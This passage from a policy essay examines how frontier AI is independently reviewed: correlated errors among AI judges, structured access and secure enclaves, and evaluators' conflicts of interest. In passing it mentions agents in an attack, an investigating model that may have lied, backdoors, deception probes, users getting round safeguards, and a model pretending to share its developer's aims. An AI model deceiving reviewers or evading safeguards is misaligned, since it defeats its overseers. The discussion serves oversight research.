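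Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested a wider range of settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) and found that limiting communication helped only in a narrow part of that range. It helped when the problem was hard to learn about, that is, when there were few researchers, each trial was small and the two options were almost equally good. In other settings, researchers who shared everything were about as reliable and reached their conclusions faster.

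Reviews of advanced AI look more like the narrow part of the model's range than the rest, since panels are small and the evidence is thin and ambiguous. This is only an analogy, and nobody has fitted the model to a real panel. Reviewers would still need to talk at some point, because Zollman's benefit comes from keeping rival ideas alive for a while, and the community has to share its results in the end.

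These models and the arithmetic of correlated errors suggest having at least two teams answer the same question separately. Each team would choose its own tests and write down its estimate and reasons before seeing any other team's. The teams would then confer and publish both their original estimates and any changes. A team that can demonstrate a flaw should tell the developer at once, since waiting would only delay the repair. This procedure would also give some protection against groupthink, a cohesive group's tendency to seek agreement instead of examining alternatives.

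When the teams do confer, they need to exchange evidence as well as verdicts. In Duijf's own model, people form opinions from sources, and two people may rely on the same source without realising it. In one version, groups give a piece of evidence extra weight each time another member mentions it. Two AI review teams could likewise count one developer's summary of its monitoring records as two separate confirmations. Fazelpour and Fleisher also recommend that people who disagree share their justifications, and they identify control over who hears from whom as another way to benefit more from disagreement.

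When reviewers work in separate teams, the developer's staff must answer many of the same questions twice, and each team sees only part of what the panel has discovered. If reviewers have two weeks before a release, it may be better to split the work between them and accept a single opinion on each part. Separate teams make most sense for a few decisive questions on which a shared mistake would be very harmful.

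### Reviewers who rely on the same AI models

Keeping two teams apart will do little good if both ask the same AI model to read the evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examines the Hugging Face attack, shows why reviewers are tempted to do so. The investigators had about 1,300 records of what OpenAI's agents did and thought, most of them very long, and over a million entries from the agents' message board. They used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits to analyse this material with agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Those agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of the results by hand.

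GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent whose record it was reading, which may have made their account of that agent too charitable. They noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident they would have caught them. They add that such an investigation could not have been done in the time available without AI. Forbidding reviewers to use AI tools is therefore unrealistic when the records run to millions of words.

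Using a different company's model may help less than one would expect. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 130 models on multiple-choice tests, using a similarity measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

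Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' written answers. The markers gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. In one case, a Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model at 71% and a Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate. If this carries over to safety reviews, an AI tool may be most lenient with systems that make mistakes similar to its own.

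These were multiple-choice tests of models that are now old, but newer work has found similar results. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three rival companies, to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so by the effective-number formula the three count as 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake nearly eight times as often as independent judges would have.

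In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, and their judgments amounted to about 2.2 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Kohli's comparison figures for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three sets of questions, which suggests that people's errors on these tasks overlap much less than the models' do.

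For a rough estimate of the effect on a human panel, suppose six reviewers make independent errors of their own, but half the variance in each one's final estimate comes from errors in an AI model's analysis. If all six use the same model and receive the same analysis, their errors correlate at 0.5 and they are equivalent to about 1.7 independent reviewers. If each uses a different leading model, and those models' errors correlate at 0.56, the correlation between reviewers falls to 0.28 and they are equivalent to 2.5 independent reviewers, still less than half of the six the panel was meant to provide.

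Hossain and colleagues found that mixing strong models with weaker ones that anyone can download increased independence. Adding five of these weaker models to a group of six leading models raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90% to 91.5%. But the GPT, Claude and Grok models alone, a less independent group of better judges, reached 93.3%. Review teams face the same trade-off between independence and accuracy when they choose tools. They could use different models for the main analysis and have people read a random sample of the raw records before seeing any AI summary, so at least part of each team's judgment does not depend on a model.

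## The view that access should widen without releasing the weights

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own computers and still let hundreds of people study the model without being able to copy it. Some researchers therefore think developers need not choose between releasing a model and restricting it to a small panel. This approach is usually called structured access. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) takes the term from Toby Shevlane, who used it for controlled interactions that prevent people from using an AI system harmfully and from modifying or reproducing it to get round the controls.

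Structured access might combine the strengths of the two previous views. Many kinds of people can examine the model, and in more depth than an ordinary customer can, so nobody has to know in advance who will notice a flaw. Bucknall and Trager interviewed AI researchers and found that access strongly influenced what people chose to study, and that some had dropped projects on behaviour that only the most capable models show. They recommended that developers build "research APIs" for trusted outsiders. An API, or application programming interface, lets a program send requests to a model and receive its answers.

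### From ordinary queries to the inside of a model

The shallowest form of access, which every customer has, is sending a prompt and reading the answer. Many useful tests need nothing more, and a developer can offer this access to thousands of people. But nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible prompts, and the model's safeguards may hide what it could do without them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that queries are also an unreliable way to find backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves.

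A developer can go further and let reviewers query a version without safeguards. This may be a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, or the normal model with its filters switched off. If the public version declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, a reviewer cannot tell whether the model is unable to explain it or the safeguards prevented it from doing so. Testing the helpful-only version usually resolves this, but that version would be just as useful to someone who wanted to grow the pathogen.

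Reviewers can also learn more from each query if the interface reports probabilities. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A reviewer who asks 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, since 1 − 0.9999^1,000 is 0.095. If the interface shows token probabilities for any text the reviewer enters, the reviewer can enter the dangerous answer and multiply the probabilities of its tokens to get the figure of one in 10,000 with one query. Real dangerous answers come in many wordings, so the reduction in queries is smaller in practice, but it is still large.

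Fine-tuning means training a model further on new examples. Reviewers use it to bring out abilities that a model has but does not normally show, which gives a better estimate of the worst it could do. They can also use it to find out how easily someone could train the safeguards away. Reviewers can do all of this without holding the model's weights, through an interface where they upload the examples, the developer's servers do the training, and they then query the altered model.

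A deeper form of access lets reviewers read and edit activations, the numbers a network computes for a given input. Unlike the weights, activations change with each input. A reviewer might train a simple detector to recognise the pattern of activations that appears when a model is deceiving someone, then change that pattern and see whether the deception stops. If it does, the pattern probably helped to cause the deception. To do this remotely, the reviewer sends a short program to the server, which runs it alongside the model and returns only the requested numbers.

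The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic project, already offers remote study of this kind for large models whose weights are public, so researchers who could not afford the hardware can work on the models' internals. The project is good evidence that remote study is practical, but weaker evidence that it can protect secrets, because these models' weights are already public. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet piloted full access to internals on a closed model. Goodfire's assignment at OpenAI that autumn, to study models' internal workings during training, may have been among the first cases of such access.

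Some material is too sensitive for any remote connection, but reviewers can examine it under supervision on the developer's premises. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely use document review rooms, escorts and staff screening for this. Embedded evaluators have a more permanent version of this arrangement. However, on-site work scales badly because every visitor needs a desk and supervision.

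One kind of access cannot replace another, so reviewers with deeper access still need the shallower kinds. For example, a backdoor that is easy to detect in a model's activations may be very hard to find through queries, even for a reviewer with the complete training data.

### How a secure enclave works

An ordinary interface lets the developer see everything that reviewers send. The developer may then train on their test questions, deliberately or by accident, after which a good score means little. This matters for epistemic diversity because a reviewer with an unusual idea for a test may get only one reliable result from it.

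In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) object that many proposals for secure review protect only the developer. One proposal they discuss would have the developer view and approve all of a reviewer's test code. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe from Google's side the old dilemma in which either the evaluator hands over the test or the developer hands over the weights.

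A secure enclave is a way out of this. It is a protected computing environment that runs an agreed computation while hiding the data and model inside it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out how one works and used it to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The evaluator was AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and the questions came from AILuminate, a safety test that the industry consortium MLCommons maintains. The general procedure is as follows:

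1. One party rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the fingerprints with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it.
3. Each party checks that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the fingerprints match the software they agreed to run. This step is called attestation.
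4. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both through encrypted connections that end inside the enclave. The chip encrypts everything in its memory, so the owner of the machine cannot read it.
5. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it. Either may black out secret passages, provided that the hidden code can use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
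6. The computation runs. Only the approved output leaves, it goes only to the agreed recipients, and the enclave then shuts down.

Suppose one of the questions asks for help with making a nerve agent. AVERI encrypts the question on its own computer. The question can be read only inside the enclave, where the model answers it. The answer returns to AVERI encrypted, and AVERI's staff judge it. Google cannot train on the question because it never sees the question or the answer. AVERI learns how the model responded without ever having the weights.

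The parties still have to trust somebody. Trask, Messing and colleagues say that the owner of the machine and the maker of the chip could defeat the protection if they colluded. A leak of the chip's secret numbers would also defeat it, and a mistake in the software might. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that an audit of one enclave-based service found 28 problems, eight of them serious enough that attackers might have bypassed its privacy guarantees. In one case, the system loaded some settings after the chip had taken its fingerprint, so attestation would not have revealed malicious code that an insider had hidden in those settings.

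### What the enclave pilots achieved

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops the open-source software PySyft for this purpose, ran an early trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The trial used public stand-ins for both sides' secrets, with GPT-2, an old model, replacing Anthropic's models and five rows of a biology dataset replacing the institute's test. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. The computation itself took only 71 seconds of that. The trial also left the model's architecture visible to the evaluator, which a developer with a real secret model would be unlikely to accept.

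The pilots that Google DeepMind announced on 27 August 2026 used real confidential material. AVERI's questions came from a reserve that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private questions, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. This is a good example of how structured access can add to diversity, because a national institute brought local knowledge that a Californian laboratory may lack, without having to show Google its questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the use of both organisations' actual confidential material as the advance over 2024. NIST, the American standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on such evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

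However, the protection was incomplete. Gemini relied on proprietary code that the team could not replace within the project, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code or confine it to the agreed list of functions. AVERI knowingly accepted these limits. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, so an evaluator who suspected Google of cheating would still have had to trust Google's signature and verification. The arrangement was probably good enough for an evaluator who was mainly worried about accidental leaks into training data.

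Large models pose a further difficulty. The pilot ran a small model on one NVIDIA H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes for its weights alone, or at least 13 such chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that trusted output from one chip may not give auditors enough information when a system runs on many. Linking enclaves also creates new ways for information to leak, since the timing of messages between chips can reveal facts about the model. In mid-2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that secure outside evaluation was one to four years away. It said such evaluation might require new chips, because nobody knew how well the existing ones would resist a determined attack.

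Trask, Messing and colleagues found that the main bottleneck in using enclaves was the work of lawyers and code reviewers, whereas encryption slows the chips by less than 5%. This would make it hard to admit hundreds of reviewers, because each new test brings new code to approve. The researchers hope that standard procedures will eventually make checking an enclave as easy as looking for the padlock in a web browser.

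Enclaves can also help people who take no part in a review. If the chip signs a record of which model ran, which test it took and what it scored, anyone can check that nobody invented the result. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) cites work by Schnabl and colleagues from 2025 that proves safety scores this way. The main alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, but such proofs still require too much computation to be practical for large models. An attested score shows only that a certain model got a certain result on a certain test. It doesn't show whether the test was any good or whether customers are using the same model.

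### Studying conversations without reading them

Records of how people use a model are another kind of evidence that developers rarely share, partly because users have a right to privacy. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside teams study such records: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes these as probably the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. Each team received results from its own sample of about 250,000 conversations, and no outsider read any of the conversations.

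The teams wrote questions, such as what task the user was working on or whether Claude pushed back. Claude answered them for every conversation in the sample, and the software grouped similar answers into categories and dropped any category with too few users or conversations. The teams received descriptions of the remaining categories and the number of conversations in each.

Anthropic's staff were involved at most stages. According to the company's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), they helped the teams adapt their questions for the tool, and its legal and privacy staff reviewed the final versions. Staff then checked every category before passing it on. They removed or redacted 1.8% to 3.3% of each team's categories, mostly ones that described how users had got round Claude's safeguards, and gave brief reasons. They also withheld all the answers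 to one of Oxford's questions because they strongly suspected that its wording had produced misleading results.

Anthropic also reviewed the teams' write-ups. The contracts let it object only over user privacy, confidential information, material that could help people break its usage rules, and accuracy, so the teams were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic asked for some corrections to the descriptions of the method. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and could not.

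The teams brought new ideas, and Anthropic says they pursued research it would not have thought to design. The Stanford team found people delegating consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations, although earlier research had suggested that people keep such work for themselves and delegate tasks that matter less. One of METR's questions did overlap with Anthropic's own work on programming, which gave outsiders a chance to reach a separate conclusion from similar data.

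The three teams' findings may not be very independent, because Claude read the conversations for everyone. If Claude misjudges a certain kind of conversation, all three teams and Anthropic's own researchers will make the same mistake, and none of them can read the conversations to correct it. Anthropic warns that Claude will give an answer even when there is nothing to find, so asking it to identify a problem in every conversation will produce many reports of problems, whether or not the problems exist. METR sensibly compared some of Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take with known times from an earlier study, and found that they correlated.

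Insiders also had an advantage in writing good questions. Anthropic's researchers normally refine their questions over several weeks. The outsiders could test theirs only on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, because a new privacy review after each attempt would have taken too long. WildChat's users use AI more casually than Claude's users do, and some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on the real data.

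### Levels of access and the RUSI proposals

Reviewers and developers often mean different things by "access", which makes promises of access hard to compare. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what counts as appropriate in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each of which includes the one before it.

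| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to helpful-only versions and with filters off; checkpoints; chain of thought | Topics covered in training, standing instructions to the model, how well the safeguards perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, responses of the safety filters | Detailed methods behind the developer's own tests, settings of the model's tools | At least 20 business days |
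| AL3 | Full reading and editing of activations, fine-tuning with the reviewer's own training objective, the filters themselves | Contents of the training data, full internal test reports, rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days |

They read the European code as requiring at least AL1 and think companies could already provide AL2 safely. AL3 would suit models with a large jump in abilities. Even AL1 is more than reviewers often get, since it includes model versions without safeguards and a full month to work.

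The think tank RUSI, with Google's support, convened a task force on the security risks of third-party access. Its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draws on 39 experts, who rated how much each type of access could contribute to dangers such as model theft or tampering. They rated permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous. They rated queries among the safest overall, although someone could still use the model's answers to train an imitation. The ratings are judgments, and the report acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical.

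Hurel and colleagues want developers, evaluators and governments to agree on a common language for access, develop shared standards for granting, monitoring and ending it, and revise both as evidence about incidents accumulates. Many of the safeguards they list are ordinary good practice, such as passwords that expire when a review ends. Others would affect diversity. Security assessments of evaluators before they get access will be easier for an established organisation than for two academics with a good idea. Developers would also review query patterns to catch people copying the model, which would show them the tests that an enclave is supposed to hide.

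Shared terms for levels of access may be hard to keep consistent. RUSI's report adopts the three levels of Charnock and colleagues but defines them differently. It places the raw chain of thought and the model's standing instructions at AL2, whereas the original places both at AL1. A developer could truthfully promise AL1 as RUSI defines it and still fall well short of the original AL1.

### Parity between insiders and outsiders

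Some AI safety researchers outside the large companies want parity, not just a fixed level of access. Outsiders working on safety could then use roughly the same models as the developer's own staff, at about the same time. A fixed level of access can lose its value as models improve. If employees have a much stronger model six months before anyone else, outsiders with excellent access to last year's model are studying the wrong one.

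Outsiders could end up with less access than employees even if a company never meant to exclude anyone. The company may keep its best model for internal use, release it late, or add safeguards that block legitimate research along with misuse. Outsiders may also be unable to pay for as many queries as employees run, or to adapt the model to their own tasks.

Parity between reviewers and the developer covers using AI as well as examining it. Reviewers now rely on AI to read long records, so a team with much weaker tools than the developer's will struggle to check the developer's work, however independent its members are.

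One argument for parity is that it may become easier to provide. As models grow more dangerous, companies will want systems that stay safe even if an employee is malicious. An interface that can withstand a hostile employee can probably withstand a hostile reviewer too. And if there is one outside user for every five employees who already have access, admitting the outside users increases the number of people the company has to trust by only a fifth.

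This assumes that outsiders are about as trustworthy as employees and as easy to supervise, which will not be true of everyone who might apply. A company can dismiss an employee and usually controls the machine the employee works on. Access also depends on things outside the company's control. A foreign institute would have lost access to Fable 5 after the American directive of June 2026, however good its security was. Parity seems more realistic for a list of organisations than for the whole research community, and the diversity gained would then depend on which organisations are on the list.

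### The limits of controlled channels

Wider access can expose information about a model even if its weights are not released. The token probabilities that make queries so informative can also reveal a model's internal size, as Nicholas Carlini and others demonstrated in 2024. In its last step, a model turns a list of, say, 8,000 internal numbers into scores for 100,000 possible tokens, so every set of scores is a mixture of the same 8,000 basic patterns. Someone who collects more than 8,000 sets and counts how many are independent of one another will find the length of that list, which is the model's internal size. Charnock and colleagues warn that an attacker with access to activations might recover some of the weights.

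Summaries can also leak information about users. Anthropic gives the example of a report on 100 conversations that shows 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium. The software omits the high-frustration category because it is too small, but anyone can work out that exactly one user was highly frustrated. This doesn't identify the user by itself, but it could help someone who already knows a lot about the users do so.

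The best protection for the weights is to release very little output. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries less than seven bits of information, while the weights of even a small model take up billions of bits, so nobody could extract a model through a few scores. But a reviewer who receives only a score cannot see why the model failed or notice something odd that the test was not designed to detect. Unexpected observations are a large part of what different reviewers are supposed to contribute, and reviewers can make them only with detailed output, which leaks the most information.

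A query interface cannot give reviewers a conversation with a worried engineer, or the internal documents that METR relied on at both Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer could put some of these documents in a reading room, and AL3 includes full internal test reports, but reviewers must still know which documents to ask for, which is easier if they can talk to the staff. Structured access therefore helps much more with finding flaws in a model than with judging the risk that a company poses with it. The two kinds of review can be combined, with hundreds of people testing the model through an interface and a few examining the company from inside.

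Even for finding flaws, adding users helps less if the developer must approve their questions. In the earlier example, five hundred randomly chosen reviewers had a 99% chance of finding an unusual flaw, although only one in fifty was a specialist who could recognise it. Suppose the approvers reject nine in ten of the specialists' requests because the requests look strange or irrelevant. If they decide each case separately, each reviewer's chance of finding the flaw falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and the group's chance falls to 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. A panel of ten that includes one specialist who can run any test has a 50% chance. If the approvers instead follow a single rule that excludes this kind of test, the chance is zero however many reviewers are admitted.

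Anthropic's pilot did not exclude questions for being unflattering, and the company says it did not steer the teams towards favourable results. But it chose three groups it already had relationships with, and its staff had the final say on what data to share. It chose the groups because they had expertise it lacked and because it trusted them to cope with the problems of a first attempt, which is reasonable for a pilot. If a permanent programme worked the same way, a critic the company did not know or did not trust would find it hard to get in, however many places there were.

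## The view that developers must not choose their reviewers

Anthropic chose the three teams that studied its usage data, and Anthropic and OpenAI each chose the organisations that now work inside them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* reports that experts worry this compromises the reviewers' independence. Some critics go further and doubt that a pool of reviewers can stay varied if the party under review decides who belongs to it, even if everyone involved is honest.

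### How a company can bias honest research

The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner showed in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017) that a company can bias a whole field without corrupting anyone, so long as honest researchers use different methods and the field rewards those who produce the most. The company funds researchers whose methods already tend to favour its product. These researchers can then run more studies than their rivals and have more influence on the next generation's methods. Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection, and it differs from the more common worry about company money, which is that researchers will shade results to please a sponsor.

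Their historical example comes from heart medicine. Doctors knew that extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were associated with a higher risk of sudden death. Some researchers therefore judged drugs by whether they suppressed the extra beats, while others judged them by whether patients lived longer. Drug companies could support researchers who sincerely believed in the first measure. In 1989 a large American trial that counted deaths found that patients on two of the drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

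The same thing could happen to a panel of AI reviewers. Suppose five honest teams test a model on the same cases, and their methods flag 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the cases as dangerous. After each round of tests, the developer doesn't renew the strictest team's contract. For the last column of the table, suppose also that every case is dangerous and that the teams' misses are independent.

| Rounds completed | Rates at which the remaining teams flag cases | Average | Cases that at least one team flags |
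|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% | 30% | 85% |
| 1 | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 25% | 70% |
| 2 | 10%, 20%, 30% | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 10%, 20% | 15% | 28% |

The average has halved, although no team has changed its methods. The two remaining teams also differ by only 10 percentage points, whereas the original five differed by up to 40. An outsider might therefore think the reviewers were converging on the truth. Part of the fall in the last column comes from having fewer teams, but if the developer had dropped the three most lenient teams instead, the other two would still have flagged 70% of the cases.

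A developer might drop a strict review team without meaning any harm. The team may take longer and ask for more documents, and the developer's engineers may think its warnings are false alarms. Sometimes they would be right, and dropping the team would improve the panel. But the developer has an interest in believing this, and outsiders who see only the published reports can't tell whether it is true.

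Access to AI systems matters even more than funding does in medicine, because a team without access can't produce any results about a restricted system. Early choices of reviewers may also reinforce themselves. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones until they have learned how its models work and established a relationship. This is understandable, since newcomers may misread a system they don't know, but it also lets the company block a new team's first report, which may be the one most likely to introduce an unfamiliar method.

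There seems to be no public case yet of a developer dropping an AI reviewer for being strict, and one case suggests the opposite. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but called its report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Two weeks later, METR published another assessment of Anthropic, with much deeper access. This is encouraging, but METR is the best-known evaluator in the field and the press would notice if Anthropic dropped it, so a small newcomer might not get the same treatment.

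### Conflicts of interest and likeness of outlook

Critics of AI evaluators often argue both that these reviewers have conflicts of interest and that their outlooks are so similar that they miss the same things.

Four days after Dario Amodei named METR as an example of an embedded evaluator, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) asked *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answered with a flat no. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but Gyges objects that Anthropic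 can end METR's access whenever it likes, which a bank cannot do to its supervisor.

Gyges also traces METR's funding. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a great deal. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The programme got the money from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR but admits to having no proof.

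Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a similar allegation, which Protos did not verify, that the value of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares indirectly supports METR. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in a foundation and bring him no personal benefit. That answers the concern about personal gain, but the foundation still has more to give away if Anthropic does well.

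In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) mapped the links between AI companies, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the network behind September's open letter on embedded evaluators. He found that, with a few exceptions, these organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI. Some people had ties to more than one of the organisations. For example, a METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce, and the chief executive of another evaluator, Guidelight, had worked for both OpenAI and an effective altruist charity. Bak-Coleman asked how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and their investors' charities had set up the evaluators.

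David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has also questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to the Argentine news site El Destape. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts his better-known objection, that Anthropic exaggerates AI's dangers to obtain rules that would hurt start-ups. In August 2026 he called a proposed body that would test models before release a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues. If he is right about Anthropic's motives, developers might not always choose lenient reviewers. A company that gains from public alarm might prefer reviewers who tend to find the kinds of danger that justify rules for its rivals.

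In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, an October essay for the law and policy site Just Security, Evelyn Aswad (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

Most of the evidence these critics give concerns conflicts of interest, not whether reviewers think alike. Free use of models and the threat of losing access give reviewers reasons to be gentle with a developer, but don't affect which faults they can notice. Shared careers support both charges, because former colleagues may want to spare one another and may also have learned to look for the same faults. A shared funder is better evidence that reviewers think alike, since a foundation tends to support groups whose view of AI risk it finds convincing.

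The charges need different remedies. Even if METR moved to another building and paid for every query, its researchers would still have trained in the same small field. Accenture has a much greater financial conflict than METR. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work, that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that no customer has a larger deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than Accenture. But people from commercial consulting may well question things that safety researchers take for granted. Anthropic has engaged both organizations, and each could offset some of the other's weaknesses if both examined the same questions.

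### How the evaluators respond

METR's main reply is that it takes no payment from the companies it evaluates. It is funded by donations, and its policy is to remove conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. METR's *Why donate?* adds that METR cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies. This rule seems to have become stricter, because METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has described an arrangement that allowed donations from such employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of METR's funding. Barnes conceded in the same post that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

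The best evidence that a conflict of interest affected METR's work comes from METR itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, acknowledges that METR's need for good relationships with the companies influenced the design of the exercise and some judgement calls. METR contested relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the report.

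A careful editor might have cut those claims anyway. A more serious concession was that any company could leave the exercise without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information. If a fifth company had joined, disliked what METR was finding and withdrawn, readers would not have known. Companies can therefore bias the published record by choosing when to take part, even if they have no say over who reviews them.

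An evaluator's ties matter more when a developer redacts evidence, because readers then have to rely more on the evaluator's judgement. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss, but readers still have to rely on its judgement for much of the case.

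Evaluators have responded collectively with AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to its *Governance* page, so the evaluators largely wrote their own rules. AEF-1 bars developers from exercising organisational or financial control over their evaluators and requires evaluators to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. Its checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

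In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes gaps he sees in the standard. Its checklist question about jobs covers only current ones, whereas the scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about the previous 48 months. METR could therefore correctly answer "No" even though one member of the team that assessed Anthropic in the autumn was discussing a job there. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so the general duty to disclose seems to have worked better than the specific question.

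He also objects that AEF-1 does not expressly stop a developer from controlling a rival's evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the shares, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not bar it from assessing OpenAI. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

Bak-Coleman cites a rule from medicine that would suit AI reviews well. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write guidelines, an expert with ties to a competing company may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. An AI review panel could likewise let experts with conflicts of interest look for flaws, since others can check what they find, but exclude those experts from the final estimate of risk. The panel would still need other people to search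 for flaws, in case an expert with a conflict chose not to report one.

Excluding such experts altogether would leave fewer qualified reviewers. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that most expertise in the safety of advanced AI is inside the companies that build it, and Barnes says soaring pay at those companies limits METR's recruiting. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company and to know how tests of advanced models go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. A four-year ban on former employees would probably exclude many of the people who know this.

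There are so few candidates that an independent body might choose much the same reviewers as the developers do. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls OpenAI's assessors "four good picks", although OpenAI chose them itself. The main advantage of an independent body might come later, when a reviewer who has annoyed the developer wants to review again.

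### The audit experiment in Gujarat

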